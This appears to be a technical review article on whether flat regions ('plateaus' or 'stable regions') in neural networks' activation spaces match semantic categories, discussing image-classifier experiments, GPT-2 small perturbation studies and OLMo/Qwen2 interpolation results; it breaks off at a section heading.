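One huge entry in x makes this distance large for every unit that gives it enough weight. In a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the four largest activations raised the number of edges near the data from 11.7 to 43.1, while zeroing four random ones left it at 11.6. Zeroing the six largest activations in Pythia 160M, a language model trained on general text, raised the count from 2,483 to 3,256.

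In language models, massive activations usually keep about the same value whatever the input is, and they often sit on the first token or on punctuation. A long distance to the nearest edge may therefore come from this common offset, in which case it isn't evidence that the input is deep inside a category.

### Sign changes in Qwen2 and GPT-2 Large

Most current language models have no exact linear pieces because their MLP blocks use smooth functions instead of ReLU. Researchers instead use the sign of each unit, treating positive as on and negative as off. In Qwen2, they use the signs of the gates, which control how much of each MLP unit's signal passes through.

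Janiak and colleagues counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose signs differed between the two ends of an interpolation path. Typically hundreds or thousands of the layer's 4,864 gates differed, although the output usually crossed only one transition along the path. The count is a weak lower bound on the number of edges crossed, since it leaves out the other 23 layers and any gate that switched and then switched back.

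They take this as direct evidence that plateaus are much larger than linear pieces. It does show that a single transition can coincide with a very large number of sign changes. But they compared only the end points, so all the gates could have switched inside the transition, and each plateau could then be a single linear piece in the last layer. This is plausible because the last layer receives activations that earlier layers have already moved, possibly in one jump.

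An experiment on GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer model from 2019, measures where on the path the outputs of MLP units change sign. For each step and layer, it divides the number of units that change sign by the distance the MLP block's input has moved. The division matters here too, because activations in later layers move much farther per step inside a transition.

In most layers, the density makes a medium-sized jump at the transition. It makes no such jump elsewhere on the path, or on a path between two prompts that has no transition. The evidence is plots of example prompt pairs, with no average over many prompts, so it is unknown how general the pattern is.

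These two results suggest that a single edge carries no meaning, but that many edges close together may mark a boundary. Hundreds of units can change sign between two short prompts, and it would be hard to find hundreds of matching differences in meaning. The jump in GPT-2 Large links this clustering of edges to a change in the model's output, but not necessarily to a change in meaning.

The first version of the Qwen2 paper made the stronger claim that polytopes do not correspond to semantic differences. The fourth version, which includes the gate count, uses the count only to support the claim about size. The count cannot support more than that, because individual polytopes could be meaningless even if their edges were clustered along semantic boundaries.

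In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) try to give the linear pieces meanings. They define a concept as the region where one token has the highest logit, as *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* does, so the borders between concepts are again decision boundaries. A category such as "pet" is a union of these regions. Ma and Wolfinger then trace the regions back through the linear pieces of earlier layers to find which token a hidden activation encodes.

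## Image classifiers whose flat regions cross categories

Image classifiers can give the same output for pictures of different objects, and different outputs for pictures that look identical. Most of the experiments showing this were done between 2017 and 2023 on networks of that period, though one from 2026 includes vision transformers. These experiments are the main evidence that plateaus in image space do not follow semantic boundaries, even though training stretches that space near decision boundaries.

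### Different objects with identical logits

An ImageNet classifier typically turns 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels in three colours) into 1,000 logits. As a result, many small changes to an image leave every logit practically unchanged. This can be useful, because the answer shouldn't depend on the background. It becomes a fault when such changes together turn the image into a picture of something else. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call this fault excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*.

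Jacobsen and colleagues looked for images that look different but have the same logits, using a classifier that can also run backwards, from output to image. Its output has as many numbers as the image. The first 1,000 are the logits, and the rest play no part in the prediction. The network loses no information, so each complete set of output numbers corresponds to exactly one image. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first.

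On MNIST, gradually changing the remaining numbers could turn virtually any digit into any other while the logits stayed fixed. An interpolation test would show this as a perfectly flat line. Saturation can't explain the flatness, because the logits themselves do not change.

The classifier had a 29.5% error rate on ImageNet, slightly lower than the 30.4% of a ResNet-18. An ordinary ResNet-152 had the same fault when the researchers adjusted one image until its logits approximately matched those of another. However, the ImageNet evidence consists mainly of example pictures rather than labels collected from people.

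Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the correct category but doesn't encourage the network to use all the evidence for it. To show this, they added one pixel to each MNIST training digit, whose position indicated the category. A ResNet misclassified none of the digits with the pixel but 73.8% of those without it, compared with 90% for random guessing. Their invertible network misclassified 57.1% of digits without the pixel. A modified objective, which discouraged information about the category in the unused numbers, reduced this to 34.7%. After training with that objective, changing the unused numbers altered a digit's style but not its identity.

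### Level-set traversal

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found similar failures in ordinary networks using an algorithm called level-set traversal. A level set contains all inputs to which a network gives the same confidence (softmax probability) for some category. The algorithm moves from one image toward an image of another category in small steps meant to keep it on the level set. In one example, it starts from a goose and moves toward a Scottish terrier.

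1. Subtract the current image from the terrier image. The result, Δ, is the change still needed.
2. Compute g, the direction in which a small step lowers the confidence in "goose" fastest.
3. Remove the part of Δ that lies along g, which leaves Δ⊥ = Δ − (g·Δ / ||g||²) g. A small step along Δ⊥ keeps the confidence nearly constant.
4. Move the image by 1% of Δ⊥.
5. Add a small correction in the direction that raises the confidence, changing no pixel value by more than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This makes up for losses caused by the curvature of the level set.
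6. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below its starting value. Otherwise repeat, up to 400 times.

The researchers applied this to about 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with five targets each. They used ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Adversarial training means training on adversarial images with their correct labels. The distances in the table are root-mean-square differences per pixel value.

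| Network | Distance from final image to target | Confidence at source | Average confidence on straight path | Average confidence over triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.008 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 0.029 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 0.011 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 0.046 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

A distance of 0.008 is about two of the 255 steps in brightness. A person sees a terrier in the final image, but the ordinary ResNet-50 still gives "goose" a very high probability. The algorithm's route is curved, but confidence in "goose" also stays high along the straight line from the goose to the final image.

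Staying on the level set hardly slows the approach. Steps of 1% straight towards the target would reduce the distance to 37% every 100 steps. The measured distance fell almost as fast, from 0.141 after 100 steps to 0.052 after 200 and 0.019 after 300. This is plausible because each step excludes only one of 150,528 directions. The correction in step 5 is small, but without it the final distance was 0.093 instead of 0.008.

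At corresponding points, the straight line to the final altered terrier image and the straight line to the real terrier photograph are at most 0.008 apart. The line to the altered terrier crosses no decision boundary, but the line to the real terrier must cross one if the network classifies that photograph correctly. In the mixtures of horse and frog that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues studied, such a crossing lay roughly in the middle. A difference too small to see can therefore move a transition a long way along a path or remove it, so a single interpolation between two images is weak evidence about where a category ends.

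The goose region is also smaller than these lines suggest. The last column of the table gives the average confidence over triangles whose corners are the source and two final images. For the ordinary ResNet-50, only about half of each triangle has a confidence within 0.1 of the source's. Confidence collapses when the straight line is extended even slightly past the final image. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare the region to a star with a very large number of arms, possibly one for every image of another category. They measure a probability, so saturation may explain some of the flatness, which it does not for the identical logits of Jacobsen and colleagues.

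### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made the equivalent for neural networks. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the activations it produced at a chosen stage of a network closely matched those produced by a natural image. All later stages, including the prediction, then match too. They kept only metamers that the network put in the same category as the original image and whose activations matched the original's far more closely than those of randomly paired images match each other.

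About 20 people per experiment sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early stages looked like the original images. For all ten standard vision networks in the study, people recognized fewer metamers from later stages, and their accuracy was close to chance for the last stages. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech networks in a test where listeners chose among 793 words.

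These matches are in hidden activations, so the final softmax doesn't affect them. But the mismatch differs from the one between goose and terrier because most late metamers look like noise, so people would assign them to no category instead of a different one. Feather and colleagues also didn't examine the images between a photograph and its metamer, so under Nonaka's definition of a plateau, the two could belong to separate pieces.

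One network's metamers were usually also unrecognisable to other networks, and those that other networks recognised better were easier for people to recognise too. If categories determined which inputs a network treats alike, networks that had learned the same categories should mostly treat the same inputs alike. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of this invariance is specific to each network.

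### Whether the mismatch needs unnatural images

These images are artificial, so plateaus might still match categories for real images. This objection is strong for metamers that look like noise. It is weaker for level-set traversal, where the final image is almost a real photograph, although it contains a faint pattern that a photograph wouldn't have and the intermediate images look like double exposures. People easily read the altered 3 from Tramèr and colleagues as a 5, but even an unlimited sample of MNIST digits might not contain it.

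Jacobsen and colleagues also give a synthetic example in which the reply fails. The task is to tell which of two spheres in 100-dimensional space, with radii of 1 and 10, a point lies on. Their network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. The moved points are valid examples of the other category, because the task defines the label by the sphere. Such points must be rare, since otherwise they would have lowered the measured accuracy.

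In the extra-pixel experiment, the network misclassified ordinary MNIST digits after training on unusual images. Its regions matched the categories perfectly on data like the training data, but only because the pixel always agreed with the digit there. A match on familiar data may therefore reflect a shortcut, in which case it fails on data where the shortcut no longer works.

Even on real photographs, a network's predictions match the categories only when it classifies correctly. The ResNet-50 that Jacobsen and colleagues list for comparison misclassified 24.7% of ImageNet's validation images. The reply therefore holds only in a weaker form, that an accurate classifier's regions mostly agree with the categories on data that resemble the training data. How far the agreement extends beyond those data depends on which features the network uses.

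### Small changes that flip the answer

Adversarial images show the opposite fault, high sensitivity where no category ends. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that if changes can be any size, the same image can show both this fault and excessive invariance. The altered terrier is an adversarial image if we start from the real terrier, and a case of excessive invariance if we start from the goose.

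Adversarial changes go in unusual directions. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) studied two small networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose images each consist of 3,072 numbers. They found 200 directions in which the decision boundary curves strongly near many different images, and noise in these directions caused far more errors than other noise. They then measured what fraction of the length of various changes lay within these 200 directions.

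| Change to an image | First network (LeNet) | Second network (NiN) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial change | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two random images | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The value for random noise is about what is expected by chance, √(200/3,072) ≈ 0.26. Measured by squared length, the sensitive directions contain about 41% of an adversarial change to the first network's input but only 1% of the difference between two images. Two CIFAR-10 images usually belong to different categories, so these networks are most sensitive in directions that contribute very little to the differences between real objects.

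### One connected region for each label

In *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) looked for signs that CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, splits each category's part of image space into many small, unrelated islands around the training images. They found no such islands. They tried to connect pairs of images with the same predicted label by a path on which the label never changes, starting with a straight line. If the midpoint has the wrong label, they move it by the smallest amount that restores the label and repeat the procedure on each half.

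The researchers tested 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds: two validation images, a validation image and an adversarial image, and a validation image and altered random noise. They found a path between every pair. The paths averaged ten intermediate points and were only about 0.01% longer than a straight line. Other networks gave similar results. The researchers checked the label at closely spaced points along each path, so a change of label between those points is unlikely but possible.

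The regions are not convex, so a mixture of images from one region can fall outside it. A random mixture of two images with the same label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not.

We would expect a region that represents a category to be connected. But the region labelled "puma" connects pictures of real pumas to pictures of other things and to noise. Fawzi and colleagues deliberately chose such pairs to study the shape of the regions separately from what the images look like. Their result is therefore evidence against fragmented regions, but it doesn't support the idea that the regions match semantic categories.

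Balasubramanian and colleagues drew straight lines between natural images and adversarial images with the same predicted label, and the median confidence in that label dropped almost to zero along the way. Fawzi and colleagues could still connect images with the same label because they let their paths bend. Each bend is a small change that restores the label, much like an adversarial change. A network's regions may therefore be so easy to connect partly because small changes easily alter its answer.

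A network's design may also contribute to connectedness. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that if no hidden layer is wider than the input and the activation function is continuous, always increasing and unbounded in both directions, then every decision region is connected, whatever the network learns. The ReLU doesn't meet these conditions because it is flat for negative inputs.

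In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested whether the regions have holes. They joined four images with the same predicted label into a closed loop and tried to span it with a surface on which the label never changes. They used six ImageNet classifiers, including the vision transformers ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, and succeeded with all 6,000 loops. In a test region with a known hole, the method correctly failed to find such a surface unless the hole was smaller than the method's resolution, about half a brightness level per pixel. The method also makes small changes to points with the wrong label to move them back into the region, and the resulting images may not look natural.

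A comparison by Swaminathan and Akgün suggests that training makes the space between images with the same label more uniform. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, they filled all 2,000 loops for trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 for random ones. Before any repairs, about 82% of the sampled points on the surface had the right label in trained networks, compared with 7% in random ones. The comparison is imperfect because the random networks put nearly everything in one category until the researchers adjusted the networks' scores.

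### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is a possible remedy because it flattens the output around each training image, but it is hard to choose how far the flat region should extend. If the region extends past the nearest image with a different true label, the network must misclassify that image. Keeping the region within that distance in every direction avoids this error, but may leave the network oversensitive in directions where the meaning changes more slowly.

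Tramèr and colleagues tested MNIST classifiers on digits altered to make people read them as a different digit, with labels from forty people. When pixel values could change by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, the automated method of altering digits succeeded for only 21 of 100. On successful alterations of this size, an ordinary network gave people's new label 33% of the time, and a network adversarially trained for changes of up to 0.3 never did. Across a series of networks, training against larger changes led to less agreement with people's labels.

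Another network came with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could change its answer from the original label. On 100 digits that the automated method altered within this limit, the network agreed with people only about 60% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with them 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but the plateau it guarantees extends across real changes of category.

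The results for larger networks are mixed. In the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the average confidence over the triangles from 0.56 to 0.83. Part of this increase could come from the triangles' corners staying farther from the target images, at a distance of 0.029 instead of 0.008. But when Balasubramanian and colleagues stopped the ordinary ResNet-50 early, its average confidence was 0.61 at a distance of 0.019 and 0.70 at 0.052, so distance alone doesn't explain the 0.83. In DeiT-S, adversarial training lowered the average confidence, and the final images contained visible traces of the source.

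Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers from the late layers of vision networks easier to recognise in every case, though never as easy as natural images. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

These findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of invariance. Tramèr and colleagues studied the final label under small input changes, while Feather and colleagues studied internal activations under input changes of any size. Adversarial training can bring a network's activations closer to human perception while also making its label too stable near a particular image.

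A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building such a measure is as hard as classifying the images, because anyone who had it could classify every image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

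## GPT-2 small: plateaus around real activations

The first search for plateaus in a language model was motivated by a theory about how models store features, rather than about categories. Language models seem to use far more features than their activations have dimensions. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions at each token position, but researchers describe them using around 20,000 candidate features. They get these features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions, called latents, from a large set.

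### Why superposition calls for error correction

A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions.

The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, but this also picks up a little of every other active feature, which is called interference. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a dot product of about 0.036 (1/√768), positive or negative. If 100 features of strength 1 are active, these small contributions typically add up to about √100 × 0.036 = 0.36. A feature that is off then reads as about 0.36 or −0.36 instead of 0.

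Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how a network could compute with such features as well as store them. In their model, every feature is either 0 or 1 and few are 1 at a time. An activation a represents feature k with interference ε if there is a direction r_k such that, for every input,

|r_k · a − f_k| < ε,

where f_k is the feature's true value. One MLP layer can then compute the logical AND of every pair of features with far fewer units than pairs. But the results contain errors of their own, the next layer builds on those, and the total error can grow exponentially with depth.

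Hänni and colleagues solve this by following each computing layer with a correction layer, which outputs the same features with much less interference. This doubles the depth, but a network of width d can then compute logical circuits about d^1.5 wide, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Correcting errors in this way creates plateaus. A version for a single feature with reading z needs only two ReLU units:

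g(z) = 2 ReLU(z − 0.25) − 2 ReLU(z − 0.75).

Readings below 0.25 become 0 and readings above 0.75 become 1, which corrects 0.1 to exactly 0 and 0.9 to exactly 1. A layer with fewer units than features can't correct each feature separately this way, so the correction layers in the theory reduce interference but don't remove all of it.

According to the error-correction hypothesis, trained language models do something similar. If so, natural activations should sit on plateaus, and moves along a feature's direction should leave the plateau soonest. A move of length 1 along a feature's direction changes that feature's reading by 1, while a random move of the same length changes it by only about 0.036, so random moves have to be much longer before any reading crosses a threshold.

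Researchers still dispute how readily trained networks compute in superposition. The usual test case is a network with 50 units trained to compute 100 features. Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argued that this network mostly exploits a term that mixes the features. But according to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a different training objective produced a network that computes in superposition.

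### A plateau of about 40 degrees

Heimersheim and Mendel tested both predictions in July 2024. They gave GPT-2 small sequences of ten tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and altered the residual stream at the last token as it entered the second layer. They measured the effect on the next-token prediction mainly by KL divergence. If pᵢ is the original probability of token i and qᵢ the altered one, this is

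KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

If a model gives two tokens 50% each, and an alteration changes this to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.51. Heimersheim and Mendel used 0.5 as the threshold for leaving a plateau in some of their tests.

The researchers compared natural activations with random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Covariance describes how much the activations vary in each direction, so the random ones have the same overall spread, though they don't come from any text. The researchers then rotated both kinds of activation in random directions.

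The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40° around natural activations, but it started rising immediately around random ones. This comparison matters because KL divergence starts out flat in any smooth network. The researchers also found this difference when they measured distances between late-layer activations instead.

This plateau is large. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical length of about 56 for activations at this point in the model, so a 40° rotation moves an activation by about 38. The average distance between two natural activations in the paper's sample was about 40.

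Heimersheim and Mendel point out that the later layers may respond erratically to random activations because training never exposes them to such inputs. If this explains the contrast, the experiment shows that random activations are fragile rather than that a special mechanism protects natural ones.

To test the second prediction, Heimersheim and Mendel needed feature directions. As a substitute, they used the direction from one natural activation to another, which should combine a couple of hundred features. Moves in these directions left the plateau at a smaller angle than moves towards random activations. The difference looked clear in the curves for individual prompts but less clear in histograms of the angle at which the KL divergence passed 0.5.

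They also tried blends of one natural direction with two random ones, and the model was most sensitive to the purely natural direction. This suggested that researchers might find features by searching for the most sensitive directions, although two random directions cover very little of a 768-dimensional space.

### A flaw in the directions

Two months later, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a problem with this second result. The direction from an activation x to a target t is t − x, and moving a fraction α of the way gives

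x + α(t − x) = (1 − α)x + αt.

Mixing in the target reduces the original activation, so the output may change because the original information is being lost, whatever the target contains.

Lee and Heimersheim instead moved x along t₁ − t₂, the difference between two other activations, a direction computed without subtracting x. In one version, t₁ and t₂ were natural activations; in another, they were random activations with matching mean and covariance. They applied the moves at the input to the seventh layer, at every position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, and averaged the KL divergence over these roughly 2 million tokens. The longest moves had length 101, while natural activations in that layer were about 82 apart on average.

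Directions that subtracted the original activation changed the prediction more than those that did not. Without the subtraction, natural directions had almost no advantage over random ones. It isn't obvious why the subtraction would favour natural targets, since the random directions in the earlier experiment included it too. That experiment had found a larger advantage, which seemed to distinguish feature directions, and Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying that he was less confident in that result.

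Directions based on the covariance of natural activations still had a much larger effect than isotropic ones, which are equally likely to point anywhere in the space. GPT-2 small is therefore more sensitive to the directions in which its activations normally vary. This is a statistical property of the activations as a whole, and it doesn't require any particular direction to represent a concept.

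The directions of individual SAE latents give no clearer evidence. They all had larger effects than isotropic directions, but only some SAEs' latents had larger effects than the new baseline. Latents from SAEs that use fewer latents per activation had larger effects. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that this may be because these latents lie closer to the directions in which activations vary most. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested directions built from prompts that differ in a single concept.

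The correction applies to the experiments on directions and does not undermine the 40° plateau result. The plateau experiment used the same kind of direction from natural and random starting points, so the subtraction was present in both cases. Lee and Heimersheim's curves also typically began with a plateau, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because they measured KL divergence.

### Activations assembled from latents

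If a natural activation is just a sum of features, an experimenter should be able to build an equivalent one from SAE latents. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, again using ten-token inputs and changing the last token's activation before the second layer.

They measured the distance between final-layer activations because KL divergence was misleading. KL divergence gave a step-like curve even when they altered the final layer's output, where no later layers could correct an error. Some of the flatness in the 40° plateau therefore probably comes from using KL divergence. When they measured distance instead, the curve rose gently at first, with varying steepness, and then sharply.

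An SAE described a natural activation with about 21 active latents on average, and the strongest one made up about half of the total. Giglemiani and colleagues used these descriptions to make three kinds of synthetic activation:

- The simplest kind replaced the active latents with randomly chosen ones and kept their strengths.
- A frequency-matched kind replaced each latent with one that is active about equally often.
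- A structured kind began with a new strongest latent, matched for frequency and at a typical angle to the old one. It then added other latents at the same angles to the new strongest latent as the originals had to the old one.

In the first test, the researchers started from natural activations and moved towards each kind of target in 100 steps, with 1,000 runs per kind. They recorded the step at which the final-layer distance rose fastest. They ran one version with steps of length 0.5 and another in which each step covered 1% of the way to the target. The mismatch in the table is the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of these recorded steps for that kind of target and the one for natural targets, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

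| Target | Mean step, fixed length | Mismatch | Mean step, 1% of the way | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural activation | 41.2 | 0 | 51.7 | 0 |
| Random activation | 52.5 | 0.44 | 64.9 | 0.62 |
| Randomly chosen latents | 51.3 | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 |
| Frequency-matched latents | 49.9 | 0.31 | 57.1 | 0.27 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 |

With steps of fixed length, structured activations come close to natural ones. Giglemiani and colleagues conclude that the relationships between latents matter and that a natural activation is more than a "bag of SAE latents". But the frequency-matched targets were farther from the starting points than the structured ones, which delayed the rise. When the steps were proportional to the distance, the structured activations lost most of their advantage, and even randomly chosen latents matched natural activations slightly better.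 This test also computes its directions by subtracting the starting activation, as did the experiment that Lee and Heimersheim criticised.

In a second test, the researchers looked for plateaus around the synthetic activations. They started from each kind of activation, moved towards a random one, and counted the steps until the final-layer distance passed 20. Natural activations had the flattest surroundings. The surroundings of structured activations were no flatter than those of random points, and those of frequency-matched activations were less flat. A plateau was still there when the researchers started from the SAE's reconstruction of a natural activation. Inaccuracy in the SAE therefore explains little of the difference, which must come mainly from which latents the researchers combined.

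This result counts against the simplest version of the error-correction hypothesis. If the model corrected each feature separately, any sparse combination of features should have a plateau, including combinations that no text produces. Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus around activations made by adding or removing a few latents. The result doesn't quite refute their prediction, since Giglemiani and colleagues replaced all the latents at once, and SAE latents may not be the features the model uses. Which features normally occur together may also matter, and none of the three methods took this into account.

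### Whether any competent model would have plateaus

In a comment on the July report, Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the superposition paper, argued that the results provide little evidence about that theory. Chan thought they would follow from two ordinary assumptions. The first is that the model behaves correctly on familiar inputs, and that the correct behaviour rarely depends on small details. For example, if a prompt gives five worked examples before a test question, changing the examples slightly changes the activations but not the right answer. A model that answers correctly must therefore give the same answer despite these differences. This requirement does not apply to activations that never occur.

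Chan's second assumption is that the model reads information along particular directions. Most random moves are nearly at right angles to any one of these directions, so they change each reading very little. This would explain differences between directions even in a network with no superposition.

Heimersheim agreed that the experiments can't show whether a network uses superposition, but replied that correct behaviour doesn't explain the mechanism behind the model's insensitivity. The top answer could stay the same because it was much more probable than the others, but Heimersheim doubted that the KL divergence would then stay flat, since it depends on all the probabilities. The final conversion to probabilities could also hide the change. To check this, Heimersheim had altered activations at the twelfth layer instead of the second, and the difference between the natural and random cases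 disappeared. This suggests that the layers in between shrink a disturbance when the activation is natural.

The two positions are compatible because Chan gives a reason why training would produce plateaus, while Heimersheim asks what mechanism produces them. Any mechanism that filters out inputs below a threshold might produce them, with or without superposition. Hänni and colleagues call the GPT-2 plateaus only "weak evidence" for error correction.

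However, the two explanations differ on where a plateau should end. If plateaus exist only because the right output rarely changes, each should extend as far as the right prediction stays the same. The favourable and hostile film reviews that both lead to a full stop could then share a plateau. If the layers correct individual features, a feature that separates the two reviews should have its own threshold, and a transition should appear between them.

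The GPT-2 experiments can't show which of these possibilities is right, because the researchers drew their prompts at random from web pages and did not sort them by meaning. Two such prompts usually differ in topic, grammar and last word, so a transition between them could reflect any of these differences. The plateaus separate activations produced by text from other activations, but these experiments don't show whether they also separate one category from another.

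## OLMo and Qwen2: stable regions compared with meaning

In September 2024, Janiak and colleagues reported that plateaus, which they call stable regions, appear to correspond to differences in meaning. Unlike the GPT-2 experiments, theirs compared prompts sorted by meaning, but they used only six pairs. They also used random passages from books, mainly to study how plateaus depend on a model's size and training. In a companion workshop paper, *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), they are more cautious, calling the experiments preliminary and writing only that the regions "may correspond to semantic distinctions".

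### Three similar pairs and three dissimilar ones

Janiak and colleagues ran the interpolation test from the first layer's output and measured how far the last layer's output moved, so saturation in the final softmax can't explain a flat curve. They used OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion.

They tested the six pairs on the smallest model, Qwen2-0.5B. The two prompts in each pair are identical except for the last token.

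| Shared beginning | Last tokens | Top predictions | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The house at the end of the street was | very / in | quiet / a | Flat, jump, flat |
| He suddenly looked at his watch and realized he | was / had | late / been | Flat, jump, flat |
| And then she picked up the phone to call | her / him | mom / full stop | Flat, jump, flat |
| She opened the dusty book and a cloud of | mist / dust | not listed | Nearly straight |
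| In the quiet library, students flipped through pages | of / in | not listed | Nearly straight |
| The hiker reached the peak and admired the | breathtaking / spectacular | not listed | Nearly straight |

For the three dissimilar pairs, the relative distance d(α)/d(1) stays low, jumps, and then stays close to 1. For the three similar pairs, it rises at an almost constant rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie on separate plateaus and that similar ones probably share one. For the dissimilar pairs, the difference between the logits of the top two predictions, such as "quiet" and "a", changes in much the same way as the distance.

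### Random pairs, model size and training

To test whether other prompts and models behave this way, Janiak and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books on Project Gutenberg. They summarised each curve by its steepest slope. The relative distance has to climb from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 1. The steepest slope is therefore 1 for a straight line and higher for any other curve. A curve that kept a slope of 10 would complete the whole change in a tenth of the path.

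In both families, larger models had steeper curves. The curves were nearly straight in untrained models and steepened during training, levelling off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The effect of training is easier to interpret than the effect of size, because a model's architecture stays the same during training. OLMo-7B has twice as many layers as OLMo-1B, so the difference in steepness between them could come from depth alone.

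The median slope could rise because more pairs lie on separate plateaus or because the transitions between existing plateaus become narrower. To check the second possibility, the researchers coloured flat slices through OLMo-7B's activation space at several stages of training. Each slice contains the activations A, B and C of three prompts, and its points are

X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P),

where P is the point closest to C on the line through A and B, and α and β run from −0.25 to 1.25. The amount of red at X shows how close the output for X is to the output for A. Green and blue do the same for B and C. Early in training, the colours blend smoothly. Later, solid patches appear, and the borders between them sharpen.

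These pictures support the idea that transitions become narrower, but each colour shows a different function of X, because the model processes X in the context of the first prompt for red, the second for green and the third for blue. Each colour is also scaled to the largest distance in the slice, so even a small change in output would fill the whole range from dark to bright.

The paper's best-supported result is that plateaus grow with model size and training, but this is little evidence about whether they match semantic boundaries. Larger and better-trained models are better at both predicting the next token and distinguishing meanings, so the sharper transitions could mark boundaries between next-token predictions or between meanings.

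### Meaning or the next word

The dissimilar pairs differ mainly in which words can come next. An adjective is likely after "was very", and a place is likely after "was in". The model's top prediction changes in all three pairs, so each path crosses a decision boundary. We would expect a transition there even if plateaus followed predictions and had no further connection to meaning.

Two of the six pairs help to separate these explanations. The curve for "call her" and "call him" has a transition, although the phrases describe almost the same event. "Her" can begin a longer phrase such as "her mom", while "him" usually completes the phrase. The curve for "of" and "in" is nearly straight, although the words have different meanings, and a noun phrase can follow either of them. In both cases, the curve fits the difference in likely continuations better than the difference in meaning.

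Part of speech fits less well. "Was" and "had" are both auxiliary verbs, yet there is a transition between them.

Six hand-picked examples can't establish whether stable regions match meaning, especially since the researchers themselves decided which pairs were similar. A stronger test would use similarity ratings from people who had not seen the curves and include many pairs for which the ratings and the model's predictions disagree.

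### What a straight curve can hide

Dividing by d(1) removes the size of the change. The following table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each row gives the distances between the output for A and the outputs at five points along a path.

| Invented pair | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and steady | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Large and steady | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
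| Small and sudden | 0 | 0.08 | 2 | 3.92 | 4 |
| Large and sudden | 0 | 2 | 50 | 98 | 100 |

Dividing by d(1) gives the same straight line for both steady pairs. Both sudden pairs become 0, 0.02, 0.5, 0.98 and 1, which looks like two plateaus with a transition between them.

If we set the radius in Nonaka's definition of a plateau to 10, A and B share a plateau in both small pairs, where the output stays within 10 of its starting value, but not in either large pair, where it ends up far outside that range. We therefore can't tell from the shape of the curve whether two prompts share a plateau. We need d(1) itself, preferably alongside the typical distance between outputs for unrelated prompts.

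Janiak and colleagues take nearly straight curves as a sign that an untrained model has no stable regions, but in a trained model they take them as a sign that two similar prompts share a stable region. Either interpretation may be right, though the curves' shape alone can't support both.

The length of the path matters too, because any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, even in the middle of a transition. "Mist" and "dust" probably have more similar activations than "very" and "in", so the path between them is probably shorter. Some of the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs could come from this difference in length. Comparing pairs whose activations are equally far apart would remove this effect.

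### The last token

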